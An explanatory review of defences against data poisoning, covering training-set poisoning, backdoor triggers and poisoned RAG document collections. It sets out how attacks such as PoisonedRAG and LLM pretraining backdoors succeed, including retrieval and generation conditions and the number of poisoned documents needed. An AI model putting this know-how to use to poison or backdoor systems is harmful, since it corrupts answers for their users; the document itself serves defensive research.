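# Input filtering and data augmentation as defences against data poisoning, and how far they depend on labelled poison

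## Poisoned data and how a defence is judged

Data poisoning means planting false or altered material in the data an AI system depends on, so that the system gives answers an attacker has chosen. Training-time poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. Retrieval-time poisoning corrupts the document collection a finished model draws on when it answers. Both are possible because builders take much of their data from places they do not control, such as scraped web pages, public datasets and open encyclopedias.

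Most known real-world cases of data poisoning are crude. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its conversations with users. The attacks researchers build in the laboratory are far more precise and much harder to notice.

### Poison in the training data

An image classifier learns from pictures that each carry a class label, such as "cat" or "otter". In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) slightly altered some pictures of Labrador retrievers in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained a new classifier on the result. The classifier then misclassified one particular, unaltered picture of an otter. The attack changed 0.1% of the training pictures and moved no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, so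 the altered pictures still look like Labradors to a person and their labels are still correct.

An older and simpler attack, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), helps show how a correctly labelled dog can change how a network classifies another animal. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar pictures lie close together, and its last layer draws a boundary between the classes in that space. Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a dog so that it still looked like a dog but its embedding lay close to that of a chosen fish. When the network learned to classify this picture as a dog, the boundary shifted to include it, and the network then classified the fish as a dog too.

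The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target picture. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%, so a builder who checked it would not have noticed the attack. But the attack was easy because Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801) and could therefore fit every picture exactly, including the poison. When they retrained the whole network, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time, even with 50 poisoned pictures.

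Cinà and colleagues sort training-time attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack tries to make the model worse at everything. A targeted attack goes after particular inputs, as with the otter and the fish. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a pattern, the trigger, into some training examples, and the trained model misbehaves whenever an input contains it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in deep networks to an experiment with digital stickers on pictures of stop signs. In text, the trigger may be an inserted word or a style of syntax. Filtering one's own data doesn't help against model poisoning, which the review separates from data poisoning, because the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

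Attacks also differ in whether they change the class labels. An attacker who flips labels, for example by labelling a dog "fish", leaves an error that a careful reader of the data can find. A clean-label attack leaves every class label correct, as in the two experiments above. Backdoors can also be clean-label if the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs.

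A class label records what a picture shows, while a poison label records whether somebody has tampered with it. The altered Labrador picture has the correct class label, "Labrador retriever", and its poison label would be "poisoned" if anyone had checked. A defender may therefore have 50,000 reliable class labels and no poison labels.

### Poison in the document collection

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, part of which soon goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, addresses this by giving the model documents to use when it answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Before any question arrives, the builder cuts the documents into passages, runs each passage through an embedding model and stores the results.

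Suppose a user now asks which disease the human immunodeficiency virus causes. The retriever embeds the question and scores every stored passage by how near its embedding lies to the question's. For a question $Q$ and a passage $T$ the score is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages (they may be the same model) and Sim is a measure such as the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, commonly five. Some systems then run a slower model over this shortlist to put it in a better order. Finally the system pastes the question and the $k$ passages into one prompt, and the generator, a language model, writes its answer: AIDS.

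*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate an attack. If someone has added passages to the collection saying that the virus causes syphilis, and the retriever fetches them, the generator may answer "syphilis". The attack changes no weights in either model, so deleting the passages would end it, whereas a classifier that has learned from poisoned pictures needs retraining or repair.

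The attack in this example is PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced. Their attacker cannot read the document collection or send queries to the generator, and can only add a few passages, for instance by editing a wiki page. Each planted passage has to meet two conditions:

- The retrieval condition: its embedding must lie close enough to that of the target question for the passage to rank among the top $k$.
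- The generation condition: a generator that reads the passage must give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues define this for the passage on its own, and expect it to carry over when other passages stand beside it, which is a heuristic and not a guarantee.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with attacks that meet only one of its two conditions, using Natural Questions, a benchmark with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Strings of random characters, tuned only for retrieval, were retrieved almost every time and produced the attacker's answer for 1% of the target questions. Text tuned only to force the answer never reached the generator, and the attacker's answer appeared for 2% of questions. Text that met both conditions produced it for 97%. However, the retrieval condition is not always an obstacle. On HotpotQA, another question-answering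 benchmark, ordinary disinformation written without regard to the retriever was retrieved nearly every time and succeeded on every question. A defence that looks for signs of tampering with the ranking would have found none in that text.

### Where a defence can act

A defender who suspects the training data can inspect the examples before training and delete the suspicious ones. This work is done only once. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), training the model that compares pictures took about half an hour, and screening 50,000 pictures took four minutes. Other defences act during training. They randomly alter the examples as the model learns from them, so that a finely tuned perturbation loses its effect, or they drop examples that behave oddly.

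In a RAG system, the defender can retrain the retriever to rank planted passages lower, which makes the retrieval condition harder to meet and adds little or no computation per query. The defender can also place a filter between the retriever and the generator to discard suspicious passages, but the filter must run for every query. Finally, the defender can run the generator on different selections of the passages and compare the answers. This tends to require much more computation. For example, a filter in *RAGuard* (2026) that leaves out one passage at a time needs $k+1$ generator runs per query for $k$ retrieved passages, or six when $k$ is five.

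### How researchers measure a defence

The main measure in nearly every paper is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. What counts as an attacked input varies. In their tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, Han and colleagues poison the data 20 times with one target picture each, so their ASR moves in steps of five percentage points. For backdoors, they put the trigger on 9,000 test pictures and count how many the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Zou and colleagues ask 100 target questions and count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejects it, as in "AIDS, not syphilis". They checked this rule by hand and found that it was off by a few percentage points. For GPT-4 under the basic attack, the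 rule gave an ASR of 97% and human readers gave 92%, while for PaLM 2 the human figure was one point higher than the rule's.

An ASR also needs to be compared with the rates measured without poison and without a defence. Edemacu and colleagues measured it on a collection with no poison, using questions from the search benchmark MS-MARCO, and got 5% with GPT-4 and 31% with LLaMA-3, presumably because the models sometimes make the same mistake without being attacked. A defence therefore can't be expected to bring LLaMA-3 below 31% on that test. The attack of Shafahi and colleagues worked reliably on images of dogs and fish, but when Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 without any defence, it succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials. Reducing that rate to zero is less of an achievement than doing so for an attack that nearly always works.

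The larger trouble with ASR is that deleting nearly everything also stops the attack. A classifier trained on almost no pictures will not learn the attacker's lesson, or any other. Three further measures guard against this:

- Recall is the share of the poison that a filter catches: poisoned items removed, divided by all poisoned items.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the clean data that it wrongly flags: clean items removed, divided by all clean items.
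- Clean accuracy is how often the defended system is right on ordinary inputs that nobody has attacked.

One comparison by Han and colleagues shows how far apart these measures can be. They planted 500 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, using the attack of Geiping and colleagues, and tested several defences. These included their own filter, SAGE, and an older method, EPIC, which drops examples that stand apart from the rest during training. The figures for recall and false positives are calculated from their counts.

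| | No defence | SAGE | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Pictures removed | 0 | 897 | 20,174 |
| Poisoned pictures among them | 0 | 480 | 60 |
| Recall | 0% | 96% | 12% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0.8% | 41% |
| Clean accuracy | 94.9% | 89.9% | 87.9% |

The two defences have the same ASR, but EPIC deleted two-fifths of the dataset and caught fewer poisoned pictures than the 200 or so that a random deletion of the same size would have caught. Thorough removal of the poison therefore cannot explain why the attack failed. EPIC deleted some 19,000 more pictures than the other defence, yet its clean accuracy was only two percentage points lower. The results should be read with caution because Han and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, and because an ASR of 5% means one success in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to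 about 25%.

The paper gives SAGE's false-positive figure in this case as 46%, not 0.8%, because Han and colleagues use the term for the share of the *removed* pictures that were clean. Both numbers are correct, and they differ so much because poison is rare. When one picture in a hundred is poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the clean pictures removes about as many clean pictures as there are poisoned ones. "Recall" can also mislead, since Zou and colleagues use it for the share of the attacker's passages that the retriever fetches, so a high value favours the attacker.

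Sometimes the sacrifice is plain in the accuracy. Han and colleagues also tested FLARE, a filter that clusters the network's internal activations, against four backdoor attacks. It cut ASR to about 10% or less in every case, and left a classifier that was right on only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures. RAG filters face the same exchange. Edemacu and colleagues remove any passage that scores above a threshold for suspicious wording. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, a strict threshold brought ASR down to 5%, the same as with no poison in the collection, but the system then answered only 62.4% of the questions correctly. A looser one let ASR rise to 9% and accuracy to 84%, close to the 85.1% of the unpoisoned system. Most users would surely prefer the looser setting, although it looks worse on the headline measure. (The accuracy here is for the questions under attack, so it is not quite the clean accuracy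 of the image experiments.)

High recall is not strictly necessary either. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisoned pictures, yet successful attacks fell from six in 20 to two in 20. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if enough of the poison goes undetected.

Computing recall or a false-positive rate requires labels that show which examples are poisoned. Researchers have these labels because they planted the poison, but someone who has scraped a million web pages does not. Researchers disagree about whether a defence can work without them. Han and colleagues argue that even a handful of confirmed poisons helps a filter substantially, and that defenders should obtain and use them. *RAGuard* describes its leave-one-out filter as one that "requires no poison labels", because it relies on how the answer changes when a passage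 is removed rather than on features of any particular attack.

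## What a defender must know to tell poison from clean data

Whether a defence can work without poison labels depends on what a defender must know to calculate how likely a given item is to be poison. The same basic probability theory applies to training images and retrieved passages.

### Poisoned data as a mixture

A defender sees a single pile of data, most of it clean. Let $p(x)$ be the share of the clean data that is of kind $x$, $r(x)$ the share of the poison that is of kind $x$, and $e$ the poisoned share of the whole pile. The observed data then follow the mixture

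$$m(x) = (1-e)\,p(x) + e\,r(x),$$

and by Bayes' rule the chance that an item of kind $x$ is poison is

$$P(\text{poison}\mid x) = \frac{e\,r(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The defender can measure $m$ by counting. The counts do not reveal $p$, $r$ or $e$.

Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 ($e = 0.01$). The clean documents are 60% encyclopedia articles, 30% news stories and 10% forum posts, so $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. The poisoned documents are 20% news stories and 80% forum posts, so $r = (0, 0.2, 0.8)$. The collection then contains 9,900 clean forum posts and 800 poisoned ones. A filter that deletes every forum post removes 80% of the poison, but only about 7.5% of what it deletes is poison (800 out of 10,700).

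Suppose the next attacker edits encyclopedia articles instead, with $r = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The same filter still deletes 9,900 clean forum posts but catches none of the poison.

Looking harder at the collection would not tell the defender which attack to expect, because both can produce exactly the same counts:

| Kind of document | Documents observed | Poison among them, if the attacker writes forum posts | Poison among them, if the attacker edits articles |
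|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 59,400 | 0 | 800 |
| News stories | 29,900 | 200 | 200 |
| Forum posts | 10,700 | 800 | 0 |

The last column only requires the clean documents to divide 59.2/30.0/10.8 instead of 60/30/10, and a defender who has never seen the clean documents on their own can't rule that out. The counts also fit a collection with no poison. Real documents differ in far more than their kind, and a finer description may separate poison from clean text better, but the defender would then have to find out many more values of $p$ and $r$.

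### What clean examples add

Clean data can expose poison that nobody has labelled. Suppose the defender somehow learns $p$ exactly and so knows that forum posts should make up 10% of the collection. If they make up 10.7%, something has added forum posts.

It still doesn't settle how much poison there is. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, set out the general result: even with the mixture and one of its two components in hand, the proportions remain open unless one assumes something about the other component. In the example, 1% of poison with $r = (0, 0.2, 0.8)$ gives the observed counts, and so does 2% of poison with $r = (0.3, 0.25, 0.45)$. Most methods escape by assuming "irreducibility", which here means that no part of the poison has the same distribution as the clean data. The right clean share is then the largest one that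 fits,

$$1 - e = \min_x \frac{m(x)}{p(x)},$$

which comes to 0.594/0.6, or 99%. If the true poison is the 2% version, half of it is distributed exactly like clean data, the assumption fails, and the formula reports 1%. Zhu and colleagues had radiation detectors and customer records in mind, where nobody is trying to break the assumption. An attacker who disguises poison as ordinary data is trying to do just that.

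A defender also never knows $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from trusted examples. With 1,000 of them, the estimated share of forum posts has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.7-point excess the defender needs to notice. The attack on encyclopedia articles is even harder to detect because it raises their share only from 60% to 60.2%. Reducing the standard error to half of that 0.2-point excess would take about 240,000 trusted documents, more than the whole collection holds.

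So filters that use clean data often apply a cruder rule and flag whatever is rare among the clean examples. Here they would flag forum posts, which happens to work against the first attack but not the second. The rule relies on a guess about $r$, that poison lies where clean data are sparse.

### What labelled poison adds

Labelled poison gives the defender a sample of $r$ in place of a guess, but only for the attack it came from. The clearest measurements of how this affects defence against other attacks come from anomaly detection, the general problem of spotting odd items, rather than work on poisoning.

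Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors that also saw one labelled kind of anomaly. On a dataset of radio-spectrum misuse, the labels raised recall from almost 0 to over 93% for the labelled kind and for a similar one, but recall for two unlike kinds dropped by more than 50%. The harm depended on how the labelled anomalies looked. When the normal data was pictures of tops, labelled shirts helped the detector find pullovers but made it no better, or much worse, at finding unlike items such as boots. Labelled sneakers, which look nothing like tops, helped it find sandals, boots and bags and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues think that labelled anomalies distort the detector's scores more when they are close to the normal data. Clean-label poison is designed to be close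 to normal data, so training on labelled examples of it would probably distort the scores as the shirts did.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar failure with coloured digits. A classifier whose training anomalies were all blue learned, in effect, to detect blue. Its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal item) was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained without any labels for the real anomalies.

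Labels can be useful even when some are wrong. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) considered two samples, each drawn from one distribution but contaminated with the other. They found that both distributions can be uniquely recovered if the contaminated shares add up to less than one and neither distribution is itself a mixture containing the other. But they assumed random labelling errors, and an attacker would choose which poison to pass off as clean.

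### How rare poison can be

In the invented collection, one document in a hundred is poison. For large language models the share may be far smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The poison was meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

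If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the corpus grows, $e$ shrinks, and so does the chance that a flagged document is poison. For example, if 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Most filters in this field do worse. Someone checking the deletions by hand would read about 445 documents for each poisoned one. For a flagged document to be more likely poison than not, the filter would have to flag poisoned documents at about 40,000 times the rate of clean ones, but this filter flags them at only 90 times the rate.

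How much false positives matter depends on what happens to flagged documents. Losing 1% of a web corpus does little harm if the losses are spread evenly, and a builder may accept it. False positives are a much bigger problem if the filter deletes most of the corpus's documents on a rare subject, or if a person has to review every flagged document.

Recall is the harder part. The filter leaves 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, which is probably too few to work, judging by the results of Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who plants 2,500 will have 250 left. To leave only 100, the filter would need 96% recall against 2,500 documents and 99.6% against 25,000, assuming that the documents it misses are as effective as the rest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that filters need near-perfect recall.

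The figure of 250 does not apply universally, though. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues did, using a more demanding backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished model misbehaved on 1.4% of triggered prompts in at least one of 32 attempts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Harder behaviours may well need more poison, which would make the defender's task less difficult.

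### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that backdoor poison is not different in kind from clean data, so a detector can't rely on such a difference to pick out poison without having seen any. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the class labels alone. The trained classifier was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats are a backdoor trigger by any usual definition, yet a collection of cat photographs could plausibly include a cat in a hat.

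An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet towards "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most of the backdoors attackers plant have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

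The hat pictures could be part of $r$ or part of $p$ in the mixture, and the pixels alone don't show which. Whether they are poison depends on their history. This argument rests on examples and assumes the defender has only the data and doesn't know how natural images are distributed. A record of who supplied each picture could still separate the two cases.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something, openly or not, and they sort existing defences by what they assume:

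- Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't.
- The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape. The hat does not fit.
- Training on the poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this, since their examples are still useful pictures of the right class.
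- Every natural feature that matters for accuracy appears in more examples than the attacker can plant. A defender can then certify that no attack below a certain size will succeed. In real datasets many useful features are rare, so in practice the certificates cover only a small number of poisoned examples.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples that have the feature, when exactly $k$ examples with it were in the training set and the tested example was not. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

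$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If a backdoor works, the model's response to the trigger must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added to the training data, because the model does not respond as the attacker wants without poison and does with all of it. To estimate these slopes, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They then deleted the highest-scoring examples, usually a tenth of the data. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had been as low as 11%, recovered to between 83% and 85% in all eight versions, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

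The result is good, but the method needs a prohibitive amount of computing. It also leaves open what to do with a dataset that nobody has attacked, because that has a strongest feature too. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. That is a fair point about security, but removing images of tennis balls, for example, would harm a classifier meant to recognise them.

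### A few trusted examples among many untrusted ones

A defender might not need to identify the poison if the trained model is still nearly right. Theorists have studied how few trusted examples this takes. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider $n$ data points, of which a fraction $\alpha = 1 - e$ is genuine and an attacker can choose the rest freely. They aim to recover some property of the genuine data, such as the mean.

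If half or more of the points are fake, a defender may be unable to tell from the data alone which points are real, because the attacker can supply a complete rival dataset. Suppose 40 thermometer readings cluster around 10 degrees and 60 around 50. The readings don't show which cluster is real, but the defender can return a short list, 10 and 50, and be confident that one entry is about right. This is called list-decodable learning. The defender can then pick the right entry using a single reading from a thermometer that somebody has checked. Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for this second setting, where a small verified set accompanies a large untrusted one. In general, the number of verified points needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only like $\log m$.

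The method works because fake data face a dilemma. If they resemble the genuine data, they can shift the answer only slightly, and if they differ enough to shift it a lot, the algorithm can separate them as a cluster or as outliers. For means, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of about $1/\alpha$ candidates contains one within a distance of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

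of the truth, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the genuine data in every direction. When at least 51% of the data are genuine, one candidate is enough. For some learning problems they need only one verified point.

These guarantees assume nothing about the poison, but they do assume that the genuine data are well behaved. To estimate a mean, the spread must be bounded and there must be at least $d/\alpha$ points in $d$ dimensions. The guarantees are also weak on accuracy, because the error bound does not fall to zero as the amount of poison does. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the trusted points can be far fewer than the dimensions, but that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists and therefore inaccurate final answers. For a simple linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous, because a model that has learned nothing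 already meets it.

A more basic mismatch with the attacks in this field is that the theory bounds the *average* error on genuine data, which a targeted attack like that of Shafahi and colleagues barely changes. Such an attack can therefore succeed completely even when the guarantee holds. The method also doesn't have to label each item as poison or clean, as a filter must.

### A ladder of defender knowledge

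Cinà and colleagues classify defences by whether the defender has the training data, a separate clean validation set, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. Examples of poison are not on the list. For the question of poison labels, it is more useful to rank defences by what the defender knows about $p$ and $r$:

1. **A structural assumption only.** The defender has the suspect data and a belief about how poison differs from the rest, for instance that it stands apart or forms a tight cluster. If the belief is right, this can be worth a lot. *ADBench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors from 2022, *ADBench* (2022), suggests that knowing the type of anomaly may be worth more than having labels for some of the anomalies.
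2. **A clean reference set.** The defender can estimate $p$ and still has to guess at $r$. The set must really be clean: in one test by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, a single poisoned picture among 100 cut a detector's recall from 99.95% to 3.11%.
3. **Synthetic poison.** The defender simulates an attack and so gets as many labelled examples of $r$ as needed. They are accurate for the simulated attack, and for a real one only as far as it resembles the simulation.
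4. **Verified real poison.** Somebody has confirmed examples from an attack that actually happened, such as the handful that Han and colleagues give to SAGE. These are samples of the true $r$, usually very few, and the next attacker may do something else.
5. **Full knowledge of the attack.** The defender knows $r$ and perhaps $e$. Hardly anyone is in this position outside a laboratory, and it still doesn't guarantee a clean separation. The defender of the invented collection knew everything and could do no better than delete 9,900 clean forum posts to catch 80% of the poison. Catching the rest would have meant deleting every news story too.

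A defence can require more knowledge of the poison than its description suggests, usually because of how its cut-off is chosen. Most filters give each item a score and remove whatever scores above the cut-off. Ye and colleagues describe a way to set it using only a clean reference set, by scoring trusted examples and choosing the value that only a fixed share of them, say 5%, exceeds. But if researchers try several cut-offs on a poisoned dataset and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate, they are using their knowledge of the attack, even if the score itself never involved a poisoned example. Edemacu and colleagues, for example, needed questions with a known attack and known correct answers to compare their strict and loose cut-offs.

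Khaddaj and colleagues tested their defence on eight datasets. In one, with 5% of the pictures poisoned, the strength of the trigger at first barely separated poison from clean data (an AUROC of 61%), because a random half of the dataset already held so much poison that adding more made no difference to the model. They discovered this by comparing the scores with the true poison labels. They then used random 30% samples of the data instead of random halves, which raised the AUROC to 99%, and deleted 20% of the pictures instead of 10%. Their algorithm takes no poison labels as input, but a defender without any would not have known to change either setting. A defence tuned this way belongs on the third rung if the researchers made the poison themselves, and on the fourth if they found it in the wild.

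## Filtering training data by outliers, neighbours and clean reference sets

Several well-known filters for training data need neither poison labels nor trusted examples, so they require the least knowledge from the defender. The defender usually starts by training a network on the suspect data, including any poison. Poison is hard to find in raw pixels because ordinary pictures vary so much. But a network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and this shows in its embeddings. The defender uses the embeddings to find suspicious examples, deletes them and trains on the rest.

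### Poison as a second group within a class

Suppose an attacker takes 500 pictures of aeroplanes, changes one pixel in each and adds them to CIFAR-10 with the class label "bird". The class now holds 5,000 birds and 500 aeroplanes. The method of spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), assumes that two such groups have clearly different average embeddings. For each class, the defender takes four steps:

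1. Average the embeddings $R(x_i)$ of all the examples in the class, and subtract this average $\bar{R}$ from each one.
2. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
3. Score each example by how far out it lies in that direction: $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.

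A gap between two groups adds variation along the line that joins them. If the gap is wide enough, that line nearly coincides with $v$, and the poison lies at the far end of it. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the $\mu$ are the average embeddings of the two groups, $\sigma^2$ is a cap on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. When 10% of the class is poison, the averages must lie nearly $8\sigma$ apart. At 0.1% the figure is about $77\sigma$. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the formula does show why rare poison is harder to find this way.

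The filter worked well on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors that made the network misclassify 74% to nearly 100% of triggered pictures. After one round of deletion and retraining, that rate was within a percentage point or two of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the backdoor still failed. The filter also deletes many clean pictures, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to filter them all. If the defender assumes at most 500 poisoned pictures, the algorithm deletes 750 from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted are clean.

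Activation clustering looks for the same second group by cutting each class in two. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress the output of the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers per example and run k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to get two clusters per class. It returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

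- Size: a cluster is suspect if it holds no more of the class than an attacker could plausibly have planted.
- Fit: the class is suspect if two clusters describe it much better than one, as measured by a number called the silhouette score.
- Reclassification: the defender trains a new network without the cluster and has it classify the cluster's members. Clean birds come back as birds, but aeroplanes labelled "bird" come back as aeroplanes.

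The clustering was almost perfect on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with 10% to 33% of a class poisoned. The first two tests were less reliable. One clean class of digits split 30/70 and a class of traffic signs that was 30% poison split 29/71, so these two classes could not be distinguished by cluster size. For the silhouette score, Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, although two of their ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. They also relied on poison labels to choose that range, because they based it on classes they had poisoned themselves.

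Reclassification gave the right answer in every case, but it detects wrong class labels. An altered image of a Labrador, correctly labelled, would probably still be classified as a Labrador and pass the filter.

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues did find a separation with single-pixel triggers on that dataset, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the attack and the filter.

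*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) refines spectral signatures for models of program code. The attacks it considers succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. Other recent filters, such as SAGE, also use verified poison.

### Poison among the wrong neighbours, or alone

The clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues puts correctly labelled pictures of dogs in the training set whose embeddings lie among those of fish. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find them, called Deep k-NN. For each training picture, the defender looks up the $k$ pictures with the nearest embeddings and deletes the picture if its own class label is not the most common one among them.

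Several poisoned dog pictures near the same fish could vote for one another. The defender therefore needs $k$ to be more than twice the number of poisoned pictures, which the defender doesn't know. A large $k$ does little harm, however. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of pictures in a class, and found that accuracy fell sharply only above four times. The vote also goes wrong if the target's class is much smaller than the others, since there may be too few fish to outvote the dogs. Duplicating the pictures in small classes before the vote solved this.

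The filter caught 799 of 800 poisoned pictures made with the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, and deleted only 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a stronger attack that surrounds the target with poison, it caught all 510 poisoned pictures and deleted 4.3% of the clean ones. These results are excellent, but the embeddings came from networks that had never seen the poison. Peri and colleagues trained the network on clean data only in the first test. In the second, they trained it on 48,000 untouched pictures and filtered only the 500 pictures, plus poison, used for later fine-tuning. The filter would probably work less well for a defender who has no trustworthy network to start from.

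EPIC, introduced by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looks for training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the network's weights. Geiping and colleagues' attack alters Labrador pictures so that together they push the weights as an otter picture labelled "Labrador" would. Each altered picture starts from a different original and can change only a little. Yang and colleagues found that few of them get close to the required gradient, and that those few resemble neither one another nor the rest of their class.

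EPIC first trains the network for several epochs (passes through the data). Then, every few epochs, it selects representative pictures in each class, called medoids, so that every picture has a gradient close to that of some medoid. It assigns each picture to its nearest medoid and deletes any medoid that has no picture assigned to it but itself. The defender chooses what share of the data to use as medoids, and a larger share means more deletions.

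Yang and colleagues tested different subsets of 500 poisoned pictures and found that only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when they trained a network from scratch. This may explain why, in the comparison by Han and colleagues, the attack mostly failed even though EPIC removed only 60 of 500 poisoned pictures. Those 60 could have included most of the 40 or so that mattered. When Yang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, about 90% of the poison was effective, so a filter has to find far more of it in that setting.

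One of their experiments included all four filters. It used 100 datasets poisoned with the attack of Geiping and colleagues, and 40 epochs of training. The attack success rate is the share of these datasets on which the network gave the target picture the attacker's label.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
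| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| EPIC (10% medoids) | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |

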